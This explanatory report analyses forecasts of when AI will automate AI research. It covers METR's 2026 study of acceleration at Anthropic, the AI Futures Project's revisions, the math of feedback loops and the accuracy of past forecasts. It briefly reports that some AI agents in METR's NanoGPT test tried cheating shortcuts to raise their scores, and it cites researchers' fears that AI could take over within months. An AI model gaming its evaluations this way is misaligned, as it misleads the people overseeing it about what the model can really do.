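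The other method extrapolates AI companies' revenue until it makes up most of the world economy. In its December 2025 report, the AI Futures Project put the revenue of the leading companies at about $20 billion a year and its growth at 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion in

ln(100,000/20) / ln 4.1 ≈ 6 years

or around the end of 2031. If revenue only doubled each year, it would take just over 12 years and the date would be 2038. Every earlier technology industry that grew this fast eventually levelled off, as the group admits. It gives the method some weight anyway, because AI could in principle do every kind of work and so might keep growing for longer. The choice of threshold is again a problem, since nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to AGI, let alone to AI that can do AI research.

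### A target chosen by judgement

The most common objection to forecasts based on time horizons is that forecasters have to make up the target. They can't measure the time horizon of an automated coder because no one has seen one. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland's central estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for a superhuman coder, a similar milestone, was ten years, and his 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. His co-author Nikola Jurkovic's central estimate was six weeks. Kokotajlo has wondered whether one month is enough in his own model or whether it should be a hundred years.

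If growth is exponential, the disagreement over targets affects the date less than its size suggests. Lifland's ten years is about 80 times Jurkovic's six weeks, or 6.3 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the two targets give dates about two years apart. The ends of Lifland's range, one month and 1,200 years, are fewer than 14 doublings apart, which would take less than five years at that rate, or eight years at seven months per doubling. A forecaster who is unsure of the target can therefore still say something useful about the decade, but very little about the year.

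The modellers accept that the target and many of their other inputs are guesses, but reply that people who forecast by intuition make the same kind of guesses without writing them down. Anyone who disagrees with the AI Futures Model's target can enter another one on its website and see how the date changes. The modellers also argue that the METR trend, despite its faults, is the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding. These are good reasons to build a model, but they don't make the resulting date more accurate.

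Kokotajlo's change of target shows that a model like Opus 4.6 can bring the date forward in two ways. It can score well on METR's tasks, and the forecaster can lower the target after seeing how useful it is. This isn't necessarily double counting, because it is reasonable to lower the target if an AI with a time horizon of an hour or two proves more useful to programmers than expected. But when the target moves with the forecaster's impressions, it is hard to tell later whether the original method worked.

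Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's paper on time horizons, found that changing just one of the AI Futures Model's 33 adjustable inputs could move its forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That input controls how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets, and he thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to estimate it. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he offers a model with eight inputs that doesn't use time horizons. It starts with the share of AI research tasks that AI can already do, which he put at 25% to 50% in January 2026, and assumes that the share rises as effective compute grows. People do the remaining tasks, which limits the speed-up according to Amdahl's law. Research labour goes twice as fast when AI does half the tasks and a hundred times as fast when it does 99%.

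Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032. He made several cautious assumptions, including that AI never takes over the last fraction of the work and that progress doesn't become faster than exponential unless growth in computing power or staff does. He concluded that any reasonable model would put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. However, he chose his inputs by looking at other forecasting models and asking around, so his date only weakly confirms theirs. He also doubts that anyone can test the model against the past, because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

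## Has AI begun to speed up its own development, and why have some forecasts moved to 2027?

AI has probably begun to speed up its own development, at least at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company and estimated in November 2026 that it was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Five days later, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to 2027. But METR's estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the public report. Anthropic's researchers also still use AI mainly as an assistant, so the speed-up may not become a runaway process.

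### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and published their report on 5 November. They saw much more than outsiders usually do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, lists what they were shown: test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, computing budgets, headcounts and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR accepts no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

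The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI created to combine a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since. METR put the ratio of the new rate to the old at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By this measure, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

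The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. A combined score has no natural unit, so a ten-point gain at the top of the scale may not represent the same amount of progress as a ten-point gain lower down. The comparison depends on how difficult each test is assumed to be. When METR repeated the calculation with other assumptions about difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which would mean Anthropic has hardly accelerated, to 2.9.

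The result also depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Without the newest results, Anthropic had put the ratio at 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which describes that model's abilities and risks. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace hadn't otherwise changed. Mythos Preview scored almost six points above the old trend, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, scored only about one point above it.

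Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement covers only "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a checkable result. Most of the METR staff on the project accepted it but still disagreed about parts of the evidence, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report. They had not expected to find much acceleration. As AI improves, each further advance tends to take more effort, so a company would normally need far more staff, computing power or other resources to double its pace.

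METR gave reasons why its estimate might be too high or too low. AECI could overstate progress because it concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, but it has sometimes understated growth in AI's practical effects. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If a normal pace was 20 points a year instead of 15, 29 points a year would be only 1.45 times as fast.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

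A company can speed up progress on its models without any help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of ability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. People could have invented this new technique without AI assistants.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd offered three possible explanations for Mythos Preview's unusually high scores in spring 2026. The result could have been a fluke, Anthropic could have used far more computing power for training, or AI could have begun to help with research. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times larger. A company can't increase the size of its models that quickly for long, so if extra computing power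 explained the scores, the acceleration would have been temporary.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but Anthropic removed the supporting evidence from the public report. METR guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration came from AI, but thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

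The 80% is a guess at AI's share of the extra progress, not its share of all the research. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the extra progress is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, the same calculation gives 1.24 to 2.6.

Anthropic's staff believe AI helps them far more than this. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

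METR had another reason to distrust such answers. In a 2025 trial, summarised in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Afterwards the programmers thought AI had cut their working time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with it. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed.

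A later survey is consistent with this. METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the typical answers were 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because knowing about the trial made them more cautious.

Staff could still be several times as productive while the company's overall pace only doubles. Suppose half of Anthropic's progress normally comes from more computing power and half from better software, and AI affects only the software. To raise the overall pace to 1.7 times normal, software progress would have to become 2.4 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7). Researchers would have to speed up even more if they spent time waiting for experiments to finish. This is why Lifland and colleagues consider a 1.7-fold speed-up of overall progress a much bigger change than employees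 who are 1.7 times as productive.

The amount of code engineers write offers another way to estimate the effect. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argued that even so, AI coding tools had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic could get done. In one common economic model, if coding has a one-third weight in research and all else is equal, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^(1/3) = 2, and a larger weight gives a larger gain. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. That may be wrong if AI writes longer programs for the same job, and he noted that others at METR disagreed with him.

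### Evidence the public can't check

Anthropic's agreement with METR allowed it to remove any non-public information from the report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its general conclusions, but it acknowledged that the public now has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could help other companies go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR.

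Anthropic has conflicting interests in how fast it appears to be moving. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when the report came out, and investors may like a company whose product improves itself. But evidence of rapid acceleration could also trigger its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

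METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic, which makes it less likely that it simply accepted the company's account. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and overlooked the chance that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. In November METR added that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration then under way.

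### What the companies say about automation

Anthropic also measures how much of its research AI carries out. Its R&D Automation Index has six levels, from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works with full autonomy. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while people supervise. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Claude led 26% of the measured work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but had not reached full autonomy in any area.

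It is hard to extend those figures reliably into a date. If the share was 1% in February and keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, Claude will lead all the work by about February 2028. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. An S-curve through the same two points reaches 92% in February 2027. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, which thezvi quotes, falls between the two. It has Claude leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

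Even if all tasks reached AL4, people would still be supervising. The last tasks to reach a level might also be much harder than the first, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI has done. Its index therefore shows that AI is taking over a growing share of research, but not how soon AI could do that research without people.

Staff interviewed by METR also said that AI was accelerating research mainly by assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Recursive self-improvement hasn't begun under Anthropic's definition, which requires an AI system to develop its successor without people. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming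 weeks".

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and said in autumn 2026 that it was making "strong progress". When its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed this goal in October 2025, he added that the company might completely fail to reach it, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*. A company can set an ambitious target to motivate its staff without thinking it likely, so March 2028 can't be treated as OpenAI's median forecast.

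OpenAI's latest safety rating also points to faster progress in AI research. The personal blog post *2027*, by therandomarchivist, reports that OpenAI's system card of 17 November rated a new version of its Astra model "High" for self-improvement. In OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, that rating meant the model helped each researcher about as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. Such a model could speed up research considerably, but it would still be far from replacing all the researchers.

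Google's leaders have begun to talk in similar terms. On 14 October its co-founder Sergey Brin said that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". He meant that researchers and models were working together on the next models, with a great deal of human help. Two weeks later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already helping the company train and release models faster.

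### The AI Futures Project moves to 2027

On 10 November Lifland and colleagues published a new forecast in response to METR's report. All of them now thought that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. Lifland's median date for SAR had previously been about 2030, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

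Their reasoning begins with the 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. AI seems to have accelerated research by that much about five months sooner than it does in the scenario *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026 at less than 4%.

The group then estimated a date for SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
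|---|---|
| Extend recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for automated work | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simplified model, assuming that better software alone can cause an intelligence explosion | 2027 |
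| Keep only those runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement between the dates is weaker support than it looks, because the methods share much of their evidence. Several use Anthropic's data from 2026, and the last is tied directly to METR's estimate. If that year was unusual, or if METR overestimated AI, many of the dates would be too early for the same reason.

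The February 2027 date needs particular caution. The group ran its simulation of an AI company many times and kept only the runs in which AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. In a typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September. Nobody has measured AI's taste well enough to show this. METR's finding that AI can't make the most important contributions alone doesn't rule it out, since a median researcher may not make them either. When the group also required the speed-up to be only 1.2 times in May, to match a slower start, the remaining runs gave a later date.

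The group had earlier put the chance of such a speed-up at under 4%, or odds of more than 24 to 1 against. To think the speed-up more likely than not, a forecaster who fully trusted that estimate would need evidence at least 24 times as likely to appear if it was real as if it wasn't. METR gave a wide range and guessed at AI's share, so its report alone may not be that strong. The forecasters could reply that they never fully trusted their model, and that a surprising result is a reason to trust it less. They looked for mistakes in the model but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

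### Nineteen months of revisions

The group has changed its forecasts several times since it published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo moved his median for the intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028 while writing that scenario. By the end of 2025 the group expected slower progress. Its new model put superintelligence in July 2034. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the Japanese technology editor 一色 described the model's dates as a major retreat from the 2027 story.

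The table gives the dates that received the most attention at each revision. Entries are medians unless marked otherwise.

| Forecast published | Intelligence explosion | Automated coder | SAR | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo: 2028. Others: late 2020s or early 2030s | | | |
| December 2025 | | Kokotajlo: late 2029. Lifland: 2032 | | The model: 2034 |
| April 2026 | | Kokotajlo: mid-2028. Lifland: mid-2030 | | |
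| August 2026 | | Slightly earlier than in April | Kokotajlo: about the end of 2028. Lifland: about 2030 | |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo: 2027 | | All authors: probably in 2027 | |

No milestone has a date in every row, so a headline such as "2027, then 2034, then 2027 again" compares dates for different events. The AI Futures Project's 2025 *Takeoff Forecast* also defined SAR more strictly than the November 2026 update did.

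The automated coder column allows a fair comparison between December and April, and both forecasters moved their dates earlier by well over a year. For SAR, Lifland moved his median about three years earlier in less than three months. His date went from about four years away to about one, unlike forecasts that always name a date twenty years away.

Large revisions can mean a forecaster is responding to evidence, but they can also mean the previous forecast was too confident. If one report about one company can move a median by three years, another report could move it back.

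### Other reactions to the report

Other people changed their views in response to METR's report, but they were not all forecasting the same thing. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave three days of talks about it. According to thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, he predicts very rapid progress and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. A takeover requires AI systems to gain power over people, which is much more than doing good research, so his dates can't be compared directly with a date for SAR. He wants companies to pause until they are much better at aligning and securing their models.

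Cotra's statement about the "dramatic acceleration" threshold was about the present and included no dates. Lifland said he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, but he didn't say he thought this was more likely than not.

Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of these changes but thought some were too large. He put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and said he would be surprised, but not shocked, if, without a slowdown, nothing close to SAR had arrived by the end of 2028. He also asked why so many people had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying. That is a fair question for anyone who had ignored the companies, but METR had seen internal data and had no products to sell, so its report gave outsiders a reason to believe claims they had sensibly doubted.

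All these forecasts depend on whether companies or governments intervene. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly.

### When progress feeds on itself

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to make the next one come sooner, so a doubling of the pace is not enough by itself. Better AI does research faster, but further improvements take more research, and whether an explosion happens depends on which effect is larger.

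Economists describe the second effect with a number called *r*, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.5, doubling the efficiency takes four times the total effort. If *r* stays constant, researchers must multiply the total effort by 2^(1/*r*) each time they double efficiency, and the extra effort needed grows by the same factor with every doubling.

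Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the amount of hardware stays the same. Once the software is twice as efficient, the same computers can do twice as much research per month. The next doubling then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort, but the work goes twice as fast, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is above 1, this factor is less than 1, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If *r* is below 1, each takes longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

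| *r* | Time for each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 59 months |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 24 months |

With *r* at 1.2, the formula packs infinitely many doublings into

6 / (1 − 0.89) ≈ 55 months

In practice, the process would stop before then, because no program can be infinitely efficient. But even a few doublings could matter a great deal, since five would make the software 32 times as efficient.

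Progress also continues when *r* is below 1, but each doubling takes longer than the last. In the first row, five doublings take less than five years. A person can therefore doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen and still expect AI to improve very quickly once it takes over research. New chips would make progress faster than this, because the formula assumes that a company never buys more.

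The early stages would look similar in both cases. Two doublings take about 14 months when *r* is 0.7 and about 11 months when it is 1.2. With measurements as rough as METR's, we can't tell from a year of data from Anthropic which value is closer to the truth.

### Is *r* above 1?

The median settings of the AI Futures Model give a rough idea of what its makers believe. In the December 2025 settings, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the last. If research speed is treated as equivalent to software efficiency, then 2^(1/*r* − 1) = 1.2, and *r* is about 0.8. So even the group known for predicting an intelligence explosion had settings under which software progress alone would more often slow down than keep speeding up.

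The November forecast kept the model's existing range of settings but discarded the runs that did not match METR's estimate. Progress may keep accelerating in a larger share of the remaining runs, but a fast start doesn't require *r* to be above 1. A company could reach SAR quickly because its AI systems were already good, even if each further improvement then took longer than the last.

*r* is difficult to estimate from past progress. If a field's total research effort doubled over two years and its software became four times as efficient, *r* would seem to be 2. But researchers would probably also have gained more computing power for their experiments during those years. If some of the improvement came from the extra experiments, the true *r* for research effort alone would be lower. Past progress also came from human researchers, and AI researchers might run out of ideas earlier or later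 than people would.

The role of computing power is the main point of dispute. The simple formula assumes that research speed doubles whenever AI becomes twice as efficient. If researchers mostly wait for experiments, however, then faster thinking helps less. Suppose that each doubling of efficiency multiplies research speed by only 2^*a*, where *a* is between 0 and 1. The time for each doubling then changes by a factor of

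2^(1/*r* − *a*)

and a runaway requires *r* to be above 1/*a*. If *a* is 0.5, *r* must exceed 2. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling would take about 26% longer than the last instead of 11% less.

Someone who expects an explosion can answer that more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a company can train the same model with half the computing power, it can run twice as many trials on the same chips, and *a* stays close to 1. A sceptic can answer that some ideas can only be judged at full scale. The largest models grow along with the company's computing power, so a full-scale test may always take up a large share of it. Which side is right depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones.

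METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms would seriously limit Anthropic in the next 12 months. This counts against an early slowdown, but Anthropic removed METR's detailed analysis of the possible limits, and METR had changed its mind about them several times during the study. A finding about the next 12 months also doesn't settle what would happen after AI had taken over the research, when far more work would be competing for each chip.

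In July 2026, METR researchers Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed an economic model of how AI may accelerate AI research. They left open whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration by itself.

### The case against a runaway

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer and investor Ramez Naam argues that forecasters have relied on the wrong data. The METR time horizon and similar measures, he says, come from tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. In real work, people often don't know exactly what they want at the start, and no automatic test can confirm when they have it.

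Naam supports this with data from OpenAI and Google about how their employees use AI. He finds that the real tasks AI can handle are much shorter than the forecasts suggest, and that the difference is growing. Between June and October 2026, the length of internal OpenAI tasks that AI could complete with an 80% success rate rose far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend had predicted. If he is right, extending METR's trend to predict when AI will complete tasks lasting a work-year gives a date that is much too early.

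His argument also applies to METR's study of Anthropic, because AECI consists mostly of tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic's models could therefore improve twice as fast on benchmarks while their usefulness in real research rose much less. METR was less certain how the acceleration carries over to broader, less clearly specified tasks.

Defenders of the 2027 forecasts can reply that METR found the acceleration at Anthropic, but Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail than OpenAI. They can also make the more important point that AI can speed up research without completing long tasks alone. A researcher who hands over fifty short tasks a day may get far more done even if AI would fail at a month-long project.

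The second reply is a good argument that AI has sped up research, but it is less useful for forecasting SAR. A company can only replace its researchers if AI can also decide what to try, notice when a result looks wrong and change direction, which researchers now do between those fifty tasks. So Naam's evidence and METR's could both be right, because AI could make people much faster and still be a poor substitute for them.

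How much this matters depends on how much of AI research is well specified. Some of it is ideal for AI. For example, a researcher who wants to train a model with less computing power can measure the result precisely and let AI try thousands of changes. The choice of which research programme to pursue for the next year is much harder to score. Forecasters who expect SAR in 2027 have to believe either that AI will soon learn to make such choices well, or that companies can reach SAR by running large numbers of measurable experiments instead.

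One test of AI working alone gave sceptics some support. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared their progress with what people had achieved. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the best agents could compete with people only up to a few thousand dollars of spending, whereas people had put about $250,000 worth of effort into the project. An expert praised one clever optimisation but thought most of the others only adjusted settings. Some agents tried to cheat with shortcuts that improved the score but would have been useless in practice.

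METR tested models only up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and left out newer ones such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The agents that Anthropic used in October 2026 were newer still. The experiment therefore shows that the tested models were weak at autonomous research, but it can't refute claims about later models.

Another objection is that AI company employees have a long history of describing the next model as a dramatic change. The forum post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more* raises this against Anthropic's suggestion that Mythos Preview had made its staff four times as productive, and favours an estimate that AI had made researchers' work only about 1.55 times as fast. METR's later finding makes a real effect more plausible, but the objection still applies to the claim of 12 times, which comes from the same kind of impression.

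Other critics reject the whole scenario. When *AI 2027* came out, the psychologist Gary Marcus called it a work of fiction. In January 2026, Malcolm Murray, an expert in AI risk management, argued that AI performs very unevenly and would need many more practical skills to cope with the complexity of the real world. He also expected "enormous inertia" to delay change across society.

Inertia is a better objection to forecasts about the economy than to forecasts about AI research. Hospitals, courts and building firms may take decades to reorganise around AI, but an AI company can change how it does research in a few weeks and needs no outside permission. The uneven performance that Murray describes is more relevant to AI research, because people could still be needed in the process if AI lacked a single essential skill.

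If AI progress is becoming self-reinforcing, Anthropic's speed-up should keep growing. A steady rise of 29 AECI points a year would mean that AI had brought a large one-off increase in the pace of progress, which fits the sceptics' view at least as well. The 2027 forecasts would look much stronger if the pace rose to three or four times the old rate without a matching increase in computing power, and if AI began to make important contributions without human direction.

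## How accurate have recent short-range AI forecasts been?

Enough AI forecasts have reached their target dates since 2016 to show how well people predict progress a few years ahead. In 2021 and 2022, forecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. By 2025 their median forecast was close on most tests, but they expected AI companies to earn about half of what the companies actually earned. Prominent people who confidently predicted when AI would overtake humans have mostly named dates that were too early. These results don't settle who is right about self-improving AI, and in the one survey that compared them, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later.

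### Scoring a forecast

One outcome can't prove a 70% forecast right or wrong, so we have to look at many forecasts together. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. For a quantity, such as a test score, forecasters can give a range, and their 90% ranges should contain the result nine times out of ten.

Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If it rains on half the days of the year, someone who says "50%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone choosing whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score rewards knowledge as well. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives each of five events an 80% chance and four of them happen. The score is

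[4 × (0.8 − 1)² + (0.8 − 0)²] / 5 = (0.16 + 0.64) / 5 = 0.16

A forecaster who said 50% every time would score 0.25, while one who was certain of all five would score 0.20, because the single wrong forecast would get the largest possible penalty.

Brier scores are only comparable between forecasters who answered similar questions, because easy questions produce better scores. ForecastBench therefore adjusts its scores for question difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* (2025) reports that superforecasters scored 0.081 on ForecastBench, better than the 0.101 of GPT-4.5, the best AI model at the time. In summer 2026 the institute announced that several models had likely reached parity with superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. In its own work for clients,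 it hasn't found AI models to be as good as superforecasters, though it admits that its sample is small.

### The surprise on MATH

In August 2021, a group led by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI's scores on four tests. One was MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems, on which the best AI system then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%, a level they hadn't expected until 2025 (Steinhardt, *AI forecasting one year in*, 2022). On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, they expected 57% and AI scored 68%. They had considered both results extremely unlikely.

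The 50.3% came from a Google model that appeared on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high. When progress comes in jumps, a forecast for a single date can look much better or worse than it is.

Bad luck with the date doesn't explain the whole error. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, which gave roughly a three-in-four chance that AI would still score below 50.3% in 2026. The contest website limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, but Samotsvety had no such limit. Eli Lifland, who took part in the contest, thought the result would very probably have exceeded his 95th percentile even without the limit.

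Forecasters didn't underestimate everything. AI improved slightly more slowly than they expected at recognising images that someone had altered to fool it.

The next year's forecasts were better. AI scored 69.6% on MATH in June 2023, close to the middle of the range Steinhardt had published a year earlier. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt judged that Metaculus users had done slightly better than he had, while the professionals in his original contest again set their MMLU forecast far too low. He had noticed the problem in advance, since their median was 72.5% and he calculated that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%. He also thinks most new forecasters don't realise how wide a 95% range has to be.

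### Experts and superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters in 2022. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
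|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Even a good forecaster will sometimes see a 10% event happen, but four out of four would be very unusual if the questions were unrelated. These four all depended on how quickly language models would improve, so the misses are closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. The experts made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

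Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were far too optimistic about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so the superforecasters didn't underestimate every technology. Their median forecast for 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The no-change rule did well because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly, but it would have failed badly on the AI tests. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't beat extending the trend. So a forecaster looking two or three years ahead needs a good reason to depart from a steady trend.

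In late 2025, experts were still too cautious about LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test. The median expert on the LEAP panel expected AI to score only 14% in 2026, and GPT-5.2 soon scored 33%. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, about three more than the forecast implied, and earlier models had already solved three between them. With so few problems, the result is not a reliable measure of how far off the panel was.

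### What forecasters expected of 2025

The best test of whether forecasters had learned from these surprises is a survey that AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 people. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, so as a group they expected faster progress than most AI researchers did.

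| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security challenges | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
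| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and only the one for Cybench was off by as much as 20 points. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, after about a third of participants had answered. Its scores of 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified made those two benchmarks easier for the rest to forecast.

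They did worse at predicting OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping people make biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are too few to judge their accuracy.

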